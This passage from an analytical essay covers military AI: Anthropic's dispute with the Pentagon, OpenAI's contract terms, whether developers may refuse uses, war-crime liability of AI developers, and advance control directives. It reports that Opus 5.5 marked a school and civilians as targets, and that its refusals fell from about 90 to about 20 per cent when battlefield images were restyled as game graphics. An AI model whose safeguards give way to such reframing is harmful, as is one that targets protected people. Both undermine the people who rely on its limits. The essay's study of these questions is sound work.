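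The designation applies to Defense Department work but not to the rest of the federal government. Vincent reported that in September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a report of the interview by the partisan site Freedom Bunker.

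Michael's complaint covers much more than the two prohibitions at issue in February. It more closely matches rules Anthropic announced on 8 October, which bar customers from using Claude to build software for targeting or fire control, or to weaponise drones. Those rules came seven months after the designation, so they can't explain it unless Anthropic's earlier terms were similar.

### What the other companies accept

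Anthropic's competitors had fewer objections, though two of them once had stricter rules. Until 2024 OpenAI banned "military and warfare" use in its terms of service. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to offer AI for surveillance or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed terms with seven companies for using AI on its classified networks. DW lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open models.

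| Company | Terms for the Pentagon |
|---|---|
| Google | Accepted "all lawful uses" by February 2026 and removed some restrictions built into its models |
| xAI | Accepted the same clause and also removed some restrictions |
| OpenAI | Allows "all lawful purposes", with written limits on autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and high-stakes automated decisions |
| Anthropic | Demanded a ban on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance; its October rules also bar building targeting software |

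One of the companies with a classified agreement said it required human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*.

OpenAI has published more of its terms than the others, and they are looser than its summary suggests. In the summary, OpenAI promises "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract forbids the Pentagon to let the model independently direct such weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the Department's policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for appropriate levels of human judgment and permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. If no law, regulation or policy requires human control over a particular weapon, this clause doesn't prevent the model from independently directing it.

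OpenAI replies that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which its cloud-only service doesn't provide. That is a barrier for a drone that loses its radio link, but a model in the cloud could still choose the drone's targets before launch. OpenAI also says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes can't loosen it. But the clause on human control doesn't name a date, and the White House ordered an update to the directive in June, so lawyers may eventually have to argue about whether the update affects the contract.

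The July principles go further towards the Pentagon's view. OpenAI no longer rules out uses connected with targeting, and it doesn't require a person to approve every action a system takes. Instead, people must make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration, the area and other constraints. The Orlo drone might meet this requirement if the commander knew about its camera. Yet Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in late November that OpenAI still says it bars the military from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The principles are consistent with that ban only if "direct" means something narrower than choosing targets within limits that people have set.

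How readily OpenAI's military models refuse requests is also in dispute. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on a contract document that called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the document was a draft and the signed contract contains no such wording. A Pentagon lawyer first confirmed the document and then withdrew the confirmation, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. OpenAI hasn't published the full contract, so outsiders can't check this claim.

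### The case for letting developers refuse

A developer may know that its model isn't good enough for a task even when the customer doesn't. Vals AI's results support Anthropic's worry about its own models. In the drone scenes, Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and 14 separate civilians in a single picture. Models from several companies marked surrendering soldiers.

The researchers also used real satellite photographs of Minab, in southern Iran, where a school stands next to a military compound. US missiles reportedly hit the school on 28 February 2026. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69 per cent of responses. This is a good reason not to let that model choose targets, but it doesn't show that Claude had any part in the strike.

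The same results weaken Anthropic's position in another way. Its rules forbid customers from building targeting software, but its model readily did the targeting. NDTV reports that Anthropic called the outcomes "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards. OpenAI's three models, by contrast, never marked the school. Unreliability depends on the model and the task, so it can't justify keeping all AI out of targeting. When the Pentagon replaces Claude with a competitor, the replacement might make fewer such mistakes, but a single test isn't enough to tell.

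The Pentagon can also test models itself. If it has flown hundreds of realistic trials in the right terrain, its officers may know more than the developer about how the model performs there. The developer's case for refusing is strongest when it knows about a weakness that the Pentagon hasn't found, or when the Pentagon hasn't tested the model at all. Even then, the developer could disclose the weakness and let the Pentagon decide, as an engineer would with a flaw in a drone's camera. It has a stronger reason to refuse if it thinks the Pentagon will ignore the warning.

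### The case for letting governments decide

Companies answer to their owners rather than to voters, who can remove a government. OpenAI argues that "accountable democratic institutions" should decide how governments use AI, rather than "a small group of private actors". In a statement accompanying its principles, OpenAI added that companies should help inform those decisions. If a few executives could decide which lawful operations an army may carry out, they would have a great deal of power without having been elected.

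The Pentagon also has a practical reason. Michael argued that companies in its supply chain build weapons, so a supplier that forbids weapons development is of little use to them. Similarly, if a commander's planning software might refuse a lawful request during a battle, she has to prepare a backup or leave the software out of her plan.

"All lawful purposes" gives most of the decision to the Pentagon, which is only one part of an elected government. Pentagon officials wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it. They also approved the targeting doctrine of April 2026 without announcing it, and Congress voted on neither document. The democratic argument is much stronger for rules that a legislature has debated than for rules that officials settle in private. OpenAI seems to accept some of this, since it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

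Judge Lin's findings also count against the argument. A government that punishes a company for criticising its policy makes it harder for citizens to judge that policy. Even if a government has the final word on how its forces fight, it has no general right to a particular company's help. If a firm won't build targeting software, the state can buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did within weeks. The question is harder when the firm has already supplied the model and soldiers depend on it.

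### Forecast, specification or rival intent

A developer's usage limit can be a forecast of misuse, a safety specification, or a rival intent, meaning an attempt to replace the commander's purposes with the developer's. One way to tell which it is is to ask what would persuade the developer to lift the limit. If it is a forecast, good evidence that the customer won't misuse the model should be enough. If it is a safety specification, passing the right tests should be enough. If it is a rival intent, the developer would keep the limit even if the model worked perfectly and the use was lawful.

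The objection to domestic mass surveillance gets stronger as the model improves, so the ban on it isn't a safety specification. OpenAI says the Pentagon regards such surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it, and on 2 March the two added wording that forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had also demanded an explicit prohibition. That demand could reflect a forecast that officials would interpret the law permissively. Anthropic may also object to such surveillance even where the law allows it, in which case the ban reflects an intent that competes with the military's. The company may well have had both reasons.

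The ban on fully autonomous weapons looks more like a safety specification, since Anthropic's leaders worried about reliability. But a specification normally includes a threshold for acceptable performance. For a model that reads drone pictures, it might require 300 consecutive test scenes without marking a protected building. That would give about 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate in similar scenes is below 1 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for the drone's boundary. Anthropic's ban has no such threshold, and it applies equally to a gun that shoots down drones at sea and a drone that hunts tanks among farms. The ban is easier to defend as a stopgap while nobody has suitable tests, but it would be a rival intent if it stayed in place after a model had passed them.

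A rival intent can be legitimate. A company may refuse to help with work it thinks is wrong, as a person may refuse to join the army. Above all, a commander needs to learn about the limit before she relies on the model. Henderson's dissent was about restrictions that a contractor states openly, while the majority worried that restrictions inside the model might stop it working when the Pentagon needed it.

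For now, refusals built into a model are a poor way to enforce a limit. In one Vals AI test, Opus 5.5 refused roughly 90 per cent of the time when the battlefield pictures looked realistic, and about 20 per cent when the researchers restyled them as game graphics. Such refusals won't stop a determined user, and a commander can't predict them. The commander at Orlo could plan around the manual's statement that the software doesn't choose targets, but not around a refusal that depends on how the corporal words his request.

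## When developers answer for how their systems are used

Suppose a later patrol sends one of the Orlo drones up a farm road, and the drone kills a farmer on his tractor. People usually hold someone responsible for harm that she could have expected and influenced. An engineer who had watched the software mistake tractors for tanks, and who could have changed the threshold or warned the army, meets both conditions. The firm that sold the drone's screws could have refused the order, but it had no reason to expect this death. A junior tester who reported the problem and was overruled had reason to expect such a death but had little influence over whether it happened.

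Developers aren't to blame for harm just because they expected it. Carmakers know that drivers will kill people with their cars, but few people blame the makers for those deaths, because cars are useful and most makers take reasonable care. Whether the drone's developer is to blame depends largely on how large the risk was, how hard it would have been to reduce, and whether the army knew about it.

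We also blame people for failing to foresee what they should have foreseen. That failure usually isn't enough for a war crimes conviction, so a developer can deserve a good deal of blame without being guilty of a war crime.

### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that for some acts of an autonomous weapon nobody can fairly take the blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a machine committing what we would normally call a war crime, such as deliberately killing soldiers who have surrendered. He considers three candidates for blame:

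- The programmer: If she warned that the machine might attack the wrong people, those who used it anyway accepted the risk. And if it really chooses for itself, she can't predict everything it will do. Blaming her would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- The commander: Her orders don't fully determine the machine's choices. The more autonomous it is, the less fair it seems to blame her for them.
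- The machine: It can't suffer, so punishing it would make no sense.

Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

The argument depends on the premise that neither the programmer nor the commander can predict or control what the machine does. This conflates predicting a particular mistake with predicting that such mistakes will happen. Nobody could have predicted which tractor the drone would hit, but anyone who knew how often its detector raised false alarms on farm roads could have predicted that it would hit some. A person can be to blame for injuries without knowing who will suffer them, as when someone drops bricks from a motorway bridge onto passing cars.

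Another reply is to blame whoever uses an unpredictable weapon. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that if people can't reliably understand how a system will behave in a given setting, they can't ethically or lawfully use it there, and the chain of command that authorises it anyway is culpable. In his view, any gap in accountability comes from institutions' choices and isn't an unavoidable result of the technology. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody did wrong. But the wrong it identifies is the reckless launch, which would be wrong even if the weapon hit nothing, and Sparrow wants somebody to answer for the killings themselves.

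Hepworth and colleagues point out that a chain of human decisions leads to every deployment. Schieman grants that people who let lethal robots loose are, in an obvious sense, responsible for what the robots do. Both are right, and an inquiry should examine those decisions, but it may not find anyone culpable. The engineer may have tested the drone on the roads she was told about, the official may have relied on her report, and the commander may have relied on the official. The farmer can die even if all three acted reasonably on what they knew.

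Sparrow's premise about just war is also open to doubt. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, accepts that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anybody acting intentionally or recklessly, and she thinks no one should be criminally liable in such a case. Wars have always included such deaths, as when a shell falls short or a map is wrong. But existing gaps in accountability do not justify wider ones. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) agrees that people already escape accountability for many targeting mistakes, but warns against treating this as inevitable.

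Sparrow's argument is strongest against a weapon that keeps learning after release, from data its makers never see. It is much weaker against the Orlo drone, because testers measured the drone's errors and its developer could have passed on the figures.

### Why developers are hard to convict of war crimes

McFarland and McCormack (2014), in *Mind the Gap*, examined whether developers of autonomous weapons can be liable for war crimes. In a passage quoted by Rethinking SLIC, a website about liability for international crimes, they observe that such weapons could take over some or all of the roles of combat personnel. This raises the question of whether engineers who make decisions that soldiers used to make should face the same courts.

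In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), the legal scholar Marta Bo concludes that programmers might be criminally responsible, as perpetrators in their own right, for some of the risks they build into their systems, though each case needs its own analysis. She cites McFarland and McCormack for the view that programmers can control a weapon's specific behaviour and effects, as well as its general range of behaviour.

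A prosecutor must first prove what the engineer was thinking:

| State of mind | Her attitude to civilian deaths | Enough for a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | She wants them to happen | Yes |
| Knowledge | She is aware that they will happen in the ordinary course of events | Usually |
| Recklessness | She is aware of a serious risk and goes ahead | Disputed |
| Negligence | She is unaware of the risk but should have noticed it | No |

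Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires both intent and knowledge. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the International Criminal Court confirmed in the Katanga case that foreseeing a risk and accepting it doesn't meet this standard. Bo says this is still debated, and notes that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the war crime of indiscriminate attacks. If recklessness doesn't count, Bo says, the law won't cover most of the cases we should expect, because few engineers want civilians to die.

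Knowledge is harder to distinguish from recklessness when a weapon is used many times. Suppose a drone wrongly kills someone in 1 per cent of its strikes. The engineer knows of only a small risk in any one strike, but over 300 independent strikes, the chance of at least one wrongful killing is about 95 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that she knew someone would be wrongly killed. But a maker of artillery shells knows the same about a large enough stock of shells, so a court would probably ask what the engineer knew about the particular kind of attack.

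The prosecutor must also show that the developer's conduct took place "in the context of" an armed conflict and was associated with it, as the Rome Statute requires. The Orlo drone's developers wrote most of its software two years before the battle, when there may have been no conflict. Bo responds that programmers may write or update software during the fighting, and that their control arguably continues until their decisions take effect on the battlefield. The first argument is safer, but it has the odd result that an engineer who adjusts a threshold in wartime is easier to prosecute than a colleague who chose a worse one in peacetime.

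Causation is even harder to establish. The simplest test is whether the harm would have happened but for the accused person's conduct. The drone wouldn't have hit the tractor without the engineer's threshold, the commander's order, or the farmer's decision to go out that day. Courts and scholars therefore add tests, several of which depend on whether the harm was foreseeable or fell within the risk that made the conduct wrong.

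Bo would limit a programmer's responsibility to foreseeable risks that it was her job to prevent. She wouldn't normally answer for training pictures that someone else had labelled wrongly, or for a confusing screen. Her responsibility for an enemy's interference would depend on whether she could have foreseen that type of attack and protected the weapon from it. This is fair to junior staff, but a company could divide the work so that nobody was responsible for preventing errors involving tractors. Bo also assumes that programmers don't yet know enough about the reliability of their data to have a duty to check it. That assumption gets harder to defend as examples of failure accumulate, and a developer who buys labelled pictures can inspect a sample.

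The commander's decision to use the drone comes between the developer's work and the death. If the commander knew that the drone confused tractors with tanks and sent it over farmland anyway, there is a strong case that the death was her doing. If the developer hid the problem, the commander never chose that risk, and her decision does much less to relieve the developer of responsibility.

Prosecutors may still charge the person nearest the harm rather than the developer. In 2018 a test car fitted with Uber's automated driving technology killed a pedestrian in Arizona. US investigators faulted both Uber and the safety driver. The criminal investigation of Uber ended the following year, Bo reports, and prosecutors later charged the driver.

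### Three invented developers

Moss writes software for the Orlo drone. During a war, a colonel tells him the army wants to attack ambulances leaving a hospital, and asks for an update that lets the drone recognise them. Moss writes it, and the drones kill two ambulance crews.

Moss knew what the colonel planned, and he did the work during the conflict. The colonel's decision doesn't break the causal chain, because it was the decision Moss agreed to help with. The natural charge is assisting a crime, which Bo's analysis doesn't cover. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, McFarland considers it alongside committing a crime through another person and joining a common criminal purpose.

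Moss might still have a defence at the International Criminal Court, where an accomplice must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. He could claim he only wanted to keep the contract. The Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether an accomplice knew he was helping, which Moss plainly did. The Rome Statute also covers people who knowingly contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, so he would probably still be convicted.

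Courts have convicted suppliers before. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher. Tesch's firm had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz. The court acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn. Its legal adviser had said that knowing about the killings couldn't make Drosihn guilty if he was in no position to influence or prevent the supply.

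Brandt runs the drone's tests. She finds that in heavy rain the software mistakes one bus in twelve for a tank. Fixing it would delay delivery by four months, so she leaves the result out of her report. The battalion later uses the drone on a wet road, and it destroys a bus with 14 people on board.

The causal case against Brandt is strong, because an honest report might have kept the drone on the ground. The mental element is harder to prove. She didn't want anyone to die, and she may have told herself that nobody would fly the drone in the rain. That looks like recklessness, so the International Criminal Court would probably not convict her. This could change if she knew that the army planned to search a road with 30 buses on it in heavy rain. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − (11/12)^30, or about 93 per cent, and she would be close to knowing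 that it would happen.

A developer might be easier to convict in a national court. Bo notes that under the US Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, reckless killing is manslaughter, and a person can commit negligent homicide without noticing a risk that she should have noticed. It is unclear whether such a law would apply to a death in a foreign war. Brandt may be easier to prosecute for deceiving the government that bought the drone, though that charge has little to do with what happened to the people on the bus.

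Leitner sells software that counts cattle in aerial photographs. An integrator she has never heard of builds it into a weapon, which mistakes a group of shepherds for soldiers. She neither knew nor had much reason to suspect that anyone would use her product this way, so she has committed no war crime and probably owes no damages.

If a newspaper reports that the army is using Leitner's software and she then sends the army an update that makes people easier to detect, she can no longer call the use unforeseen. The maker of a general-purpose model should expect military customers, so a court would have to decide how precisely the company should have foreseen the task. If Leitner had let anyone download the software, she might learn of the army's use and be unable to stop it, but she could still publish a warning that the software had been trained only to find cows.

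### The Commission's chain of responsibility

Convicting Moss or Brandt would require evidence of what each knew and when. The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, a Dutch government initiative, wants militaries and developers to keep records that would help provide it. Its *Responsible by Design* (2025) recommends documenting design decisions, changes, test results and uses to create "auditable chains of responsibility".

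It suggests three main tools. Organisations should map who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, so that responsibility doesn't become too diffuse to assign. They should keep audit trails of training data, settings, software patches, outputs and human interventions. And they should have procedures for reporting malfunctions, misuse and attacks on the system.

The report also mentions a "Chain of Responsibility" model, which Brendan Walker-Munro and Zena Assaad developed for assigning liability in teams of people and machines. The Commission uses the model to suggest what a database of military AI might record, such as a tool's intended uses, known risks, testing and the training its users need. The Commission doesn't recommend that states adopt the model as a liability rule.

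An audit trail might have revealed that Brandt hid the fault if the test equipment had recorded every result automatically and she couldn't delete any. A log she wrote herself would probably have shown a clean test. Filler adds that being able to trace how a system reached an output isn't the same as accountability, which requires somebody to answer for the outcome. Even a perfect record of what Brandt did wouldn't make recklessness a war crime.

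The Commission treats responsibility as shared throughout a system's life, and warns against leaving flaws for users who may be unable to fix them. Yet one of its guiding principles is that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions" must remain with human operators. At Orlo, the operator is a corporal who has never seen Brandt's data. That principle could make him the easiest person to blame unless armies read it together with the duty to map everyone else's role.

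The Commission proposes that companies like Leitner's have safeguards against unlawful or inappropriate repurposing, ways to track military reuse that governments could draw on, and clear ways for staff to raise ethical concerns. These proposals are not binding, but a state could write most of them into its contracts.

### When a state or a company pays

Criminal guilt is only one way to answer for harm:

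| | Criminal guilt | State responsibility | Civil liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Usually an individual | The state | A person or company |
| What someone must prove | A guilty mind and a part in the crime | A breach of international law by someone acting for the state | Often carelessness or a defective product |
| Usual result | Punishment | Reparation, such as compensation | Damages |

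SIPRI (2022), a Stockholm peace research institute, describes state and individual responsibility as complementary. A state can be responsible for a strike even if no court convicts anyone. Its responsibility covers everyone whose acts count as its own, which helps when many people each contributed a little. But states aren't liable for every civilian death. If the commander took all feasible precautions and had no way to know about the fault, the strike on the bus may not have breached the law of war.

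West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that command responsibility and state responsibility are enough to keep armed forces accountable. She would focus on giving commanders predictable systems, good training and discipline. Her approach works for a commander who ignores a warning, but works badly for one who never received it because Brandt's report made the drone look more predictable than it was.

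Crootof proposes making states liable for "war torts", serious violations of the law of war that would lead to compensation without a criminal conviction. Victims' families would no longer have to prove that a particular person was to blame. States would also have a reason to check their suppliers' tests and to recover the money they paid from a company that lied, but only if victims could bring claims against the state.

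Suing the developer directly is difficult. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) describes significant hurdles to personal accountability under both criminal and civil law. One hurdle in the United States is the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned after his helicopter crashed. A contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers it knew of and the government didn't.

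Brandt's company would fail the last condition. If she had reported the fault and the army had accepted the drone anyway, the company might well have kept its defence. That gives developers a good reason to disclose what they know, but it leaves the bus passengers' families dependent on the state that chose to accept the risk.

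## How developers and commanders can work from the same intent

Developers and commanders can prevent some deaths by agreeing beforehand which decisions each of them will make, whereas courts can settle who is responsible only after someone has died. At Orlo, the developers couldn't have known about the culvert, but they could have given the commander a way to enter it into the system.

### Built-in guesses and commanders' settings

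A developer can build a guess about what commanders will want into the software, or leave defined settings for each commander to fill in. For example, a drone that scores one point for every tank it destroys has a built-in guess that every tank matters equally to commanders. The developer could instead let the commander mark where she would most like a tank to stop, which only requires guessing that some commanders care where a wreck ends up.

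Settings make testing harder. With fixed behaviour, about 300 test flights without a fault are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that faults occur in fewer than 1 per cent of flights. Five settings with four options each give 4^5 = 1,024 combinations, and testing every one as thoroughly would take 307,200 flights. Testers could instead choose 16 combinations that include every pair of options from different settings at least once. This would take only 4,800 flights, but it could miss a fault that occurs only when three particular options are combined.

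Settings also require more training. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist who has written on meaningful human command, expects commanders of autonomous systems to need skill in probabilistic reasoning and in thinking through complicated hypotheticals. Fixed behaviour requires less training, but a commander still has to learn what the developer assumed, or she won't know when the assumption is wrong. Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all-or-nothing, yet crews badly needed to know the assumptions behind it.

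Filling in settings takes the commander time before every launch. A guess fixed in the software saves that time, but if the guess turns out to be wrong, the developer may need weeks or months to change and retest the software.

As a compromise, developers could offer a few tested presets. Testing three would take 900 flights. Presets would suit the confidence threshold, because a commander usually knows whether farmers are back in their fields but probably can't say what number the threshold should be. She could choose between "open battlefield" and "civilian traffic". The search area, the deadline and the best place for a wreck depend on her mission, so she should enter those herself. The drone's one-hour limit should stay fixed, because she can't judge when the camera becomes unreliable.

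### Advance control directives

The commander still has to work out what she wants in each situation the drone might meet. Devitt proposes doing this through an advance control directive, a document that authorises what a system may do while nobody can intervene.

The process starts with planning, when the commander meets lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists, decision scientists and people with experience of similar operations. They discuss what the system may do, what it must never do and what would happen if it did nothing, since the commander is also responsible for the consequences of inaction.

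The team then runs the operation in simulation at a speed people can follow. A system that counters cyberattacks acts too fast for anyone to understand, so the simulation slows it down enough for people to work through each decision. An undersea surveillance vehicle may do nothing of interest for days, so the simulation speeds it up to keep people's attention. For the Orlo drone, the team might compress an hour's search into five minutes, then pause just before each strike and ask the commander what she wants.

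Her answers go into the directive. Devitt suggests nine kinds of content, including the conditions the system can cope with, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and the records it must keep. One item separates the functions for which the manufacturer is responsible from the behaviour the commander has authorised. A short directive for Orlo might read:

- Conditions: open roads in dry weather or light rain. Nobody has tested the drone in heavy rain.
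- Mission: stop tanks on the north road between the mill and the culvert, from 05:15 to 06:15.
- Priority: a wreck on the culvert is worth more than a wreck anywhere else.
- Prohibited: any strike with people on foot within 200 metres.
- Anything else: hold fire, and report when the radio allows.
- Responsibility: the manufacturer answers for the detector performing as it did in tests, and the battalion commander for the place, the time and the priority.

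The commander signs it, and officers above her read a summary. Devitt suggests that the higher commander should generally accept ultimate responsibility for deploying the system.

Once launched, the system compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and takes one of the authorised actions. It logs its actions and sends the log when communications resume, so that the team can improve the next directive.

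The comparison can go wrong. Devitt describes a ground robot that is 95 per cent confident it has found an enemy truck, when the enemy has only put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels. A drone that misclassifies its situation in this way will follow the wrong part of a good directive. The "anything else" line protects people only if the drone detects that its situation fits none of the other lines.

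Devitt thinks writing the directive suits patient people who like detail and can bear many hours in simulation, who may not be the people who thrive in battle. She leaves open whether the same officer should both write the directive and command in battle. If a specialist writes it, the battalion commander's intent has to pass through another person before it reaches the machine, and Shattuck's experiment showed how much can get lost that way. The battalion commander should at least answer the questions in the simulation herself.

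Devitt admits that the first directive for a weapon might take a lot of work to write, but expects armed forces to build a library of directives they can reuse. The commander at Orlo may have had only an evening to write hers, which could be enough if a standing directive already covered the drone and she only had to add a page about the north road.

### The comparison with medical directives

Devitt took the idea from advance care directives, which patients began writing in the 1970s, largely to refuse treatment such as tube feeding near the end of life.

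The comparison helps show what makes a directive valid. A patient's directive carries more legal weight if she understood her options and discussed them repeatedly with her doctors, and misleading information undermines it. By the same reasoning, a commander who signed a directive after reading Brandt's incomplete test report would not really have accepted the danger to buses in heavy rain.

The comparison is weaker on consent. A patient's directive gets most of its moral force from her consent to what others may do to her own body, whereas a commander decides what a machine may do to other people. Devitt replies to a related objection, that commanders risk nothing by signing, by pointing out that they may face legal blame and moral injury, the lasting distress of having been part of something wrong. Those risks give commanders a reason to take care, and a signature can show who accepted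 responsibility for an attack, but neither means that the people on the north road have consented.

Both kinds of directive can fail to fit a later situation. A woman with lung disease might write that she never wants to be on a ventilator because she dreads spending her last months on one. If she has a severe allergic reaction two years later, a day on a ventilator would probably return her to her old life. Her directive rules it out even though her reason for writing it doesn't apply. A doctor might notice this and ask her family. Similarly, if a truce begins at 05:30 while the drone is out of radio contact, an attack at 05:53 would follow the commander's directive but defeat her purpose, and the drone would have no way to check with anyone.

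Advance directives have a discouraging record in medicine. Citing a 2020 article by Morrison, Devitt says they have been of some use, for example with dementia patients, but that a wealth of evidence fails to link them to the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and few conversations go deep enough to cover all the possibilities. Devitt answers that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it can't change its mind or depart from what they authorised. Restricting the drone does help, but the battlefield stays just as complicated, and the drone's inability to depart from its authorisation causes trouble after a truce.

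A commander has two advantages over a patient writing an advance directive. She can rehearse the battle hundreds of times, and her directive may be an hour old when the drone acts on it, while a patient's may be ten years old. She loses the second advantage with an undersea vehicle that stays out for months.

Adding more branches to a directive won't remove the problem. Devitt herself describes the battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. An expiry rule may help more. If the commander had to renew the drone's authority by radio every 15 minutes, and last did so at 05:25, the authority would lapse at 05:40, before the tanks appeared. But an enemy could then disarm the drone by jamming its radio for 15 minutes.

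### What integrators carry in each direction

A directive can include only what its writers know, and the developer and the commander may never meet. Müller and colleagues assign integrators to carry knowledge between the two. Ordinary systems engineers usually coordinate teams of other engineers, while integrators also have to understand the people who will use the system.

Aircraft carriers are one of their examples. A pilot took off from a stationary ship in 1910, but nobody landed on a moving one until 1917, and the first carriers used cranes to lower seaplanes into the water. Landing on a short deck became practical with arrestor gear, weighted ropes that catch an aircraft as it touches down. Ships, aircraft and rope already existed, and the difficulty was combining them in a way that worked for aircraft engineers, pilots and captains, who knew and wanted different things.

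For the Orlo drone, an integrator would bring use cases to the developers. After a week with battalion staffs, she would probably have heard officers talk about culverts, bridges and cuttings, and could tell the developers that commanders often care where a tank stops. She would also explain the drone's limits to its users. The developers know that the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of objects that aren't targets. Using the same test results, she would tell a commander that about two in three alarms on farm roads will be false, which is far more useful to him.

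Müller and colleagues describe a process in which this work continues after the first specification, through choosing data, testing, training users and making later updates. It also includes a plan for shutting the system down in an emergency.

Their subject is AI that advises governments on whether to go to war. Nobody can find out what would have happened if a government had decided differently, so its advisers may never learn that the software was wrong. A drone's mistake, by contrast, may leave evidence such as a burnt-out tractor, so weapons integrators should find it easier to learn from errors, provided somebody inspects the wreck and tells them about it.

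### The moral operational design domain

Integrators also need an agreed description of where a system should be used. Makers of automated cars use an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the automation should work, such as types of road and weather. A human driver is responsible outside those conditions.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) extends this to a moral operational design domain, which covers what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. The paper's example is a hammer, which can injure a person but ought to be used on nails. GC REAIM, the Global Commission whose 2025 report recommended audit trails, lists the idea among its techniques for responsibility by design.

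The technical part of the Orlo drone's domain might cover open roads, light rain and an hour's flight. The moral part might exclude roads that refugees are using, even if the camera works perfectly there. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest finding such limits by mapping the environment, reviewing past cases and interviewing the people affected. Engineers then build in constraints, much as some aircraft systems prevent a pilot from flying outside safe limits.

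The Commission says that this technique ensures predictable behaviour within ethical and legal limits, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues are more cautious. They consider moral constraints the hardest to enforce, because people disagree about them and can't easily quantify them, so the boundaries of the domain will stay unclear. They want people to decide whether to use a system at all, and whether it should ever operate outside the domain.

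That caution is right, but with weapons a commander shouldn't be able to go outside the moral domain on her own. As with a no-strike list, loosening a limit that protects civilians should need approval from outside her command, though she should always be free to tighten it.

In another of the Commission's techniques, the system presents "defeaters", signals that give an operator reason to doubt its output. These could help people notice the limits of what the system can do reliably. For example, the corporal's screen might show a note beside a box marked "tank" saying that nobody has tested the detector on wet farm roads.

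### Keeping the description up to date

An army can define a system's domain carefully during design and then forget about it. To prevent this, lifecycle methods repeat the same checks from the first plan until the system is retired. In 2024 a group at the IEEE Standards Association, part of a large professional body for engineers, published a framework for defence systems with nine stages and five activities repeated throughout. Assaad and Hepworth simplified it to four stages: plan, design, develop and deploy.

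| Repeated activity in the IEEE framework | In Assaad and Hepworth's version |
|---|---|
| Check legal, ethical and policy requirements | Kept, with regulatory requirements in place of ethical ones |
| Record responsibilities and pass on knowledge | Not a separate activity, but every activity needs a named person and records |
| Train people and fit the system to them | Kept |
| Keep testing, monitoring, updating and maintaining | Mostly part of the develop and deploy stages |
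| Assess risks | Kept |

The shorter version would be easier for a small team to follow. The longer one is better suited to a weapon whose surroundings keep changing, because testing continues throughout the weapon's life. The Commission recommends all five activities.

Assaad and Hepworth distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks that it meets its users' needs. A drone whose boundary stops short of the culvert can pass verification and still fail validation. Assaad and Hepworth also want tests to include the commander and operators, because parts that work separately may fail when combined.

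The Commission advises armed forces to document intent at every stage. During design there is no commander with a mission, so developers can record only the uses they expect and their assumptions. A line such as "we assumed that civilians had left the area" could be especially useful two years later, even though it may look trivial in the design file.

### When the mission changes

Three weeks after the fighting at Orlo, brigade gives the battalion a new mission. A few enemy tanks are hiding among the farms to the east, and the commander must remove them so that people can bring in the harvest. She still has 20 drones.

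Nothing about the drones has changed, so their checks find no fault. The intelligence officer knows that the farmers are back for the harvest, and the developers know about the false alarms, but neither knows what the other knows. Assaad and Hepworth's method calls for a risk assessment for the specific environment when a system is deployed, with a named person responsible for it. In this example, that person is Okafor, the brigade's integrator. She compares the new order with the design file, finds the line about civilians, and warns the commander that the drones would be operating outside the conditions they were tested in.

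This comparison has to happen when the orders change. The Commission also wants armed forces to reassess a system after unexpected outputs, but here the first unexpected output might be an attack that kills a farmer.

To decide who may change what, a rule that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt from earlier research is helpful. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability:

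responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Applied to the drones, it suggests a division like this:

| Change | Who may make it | What needs retesting |
|---|---|---|
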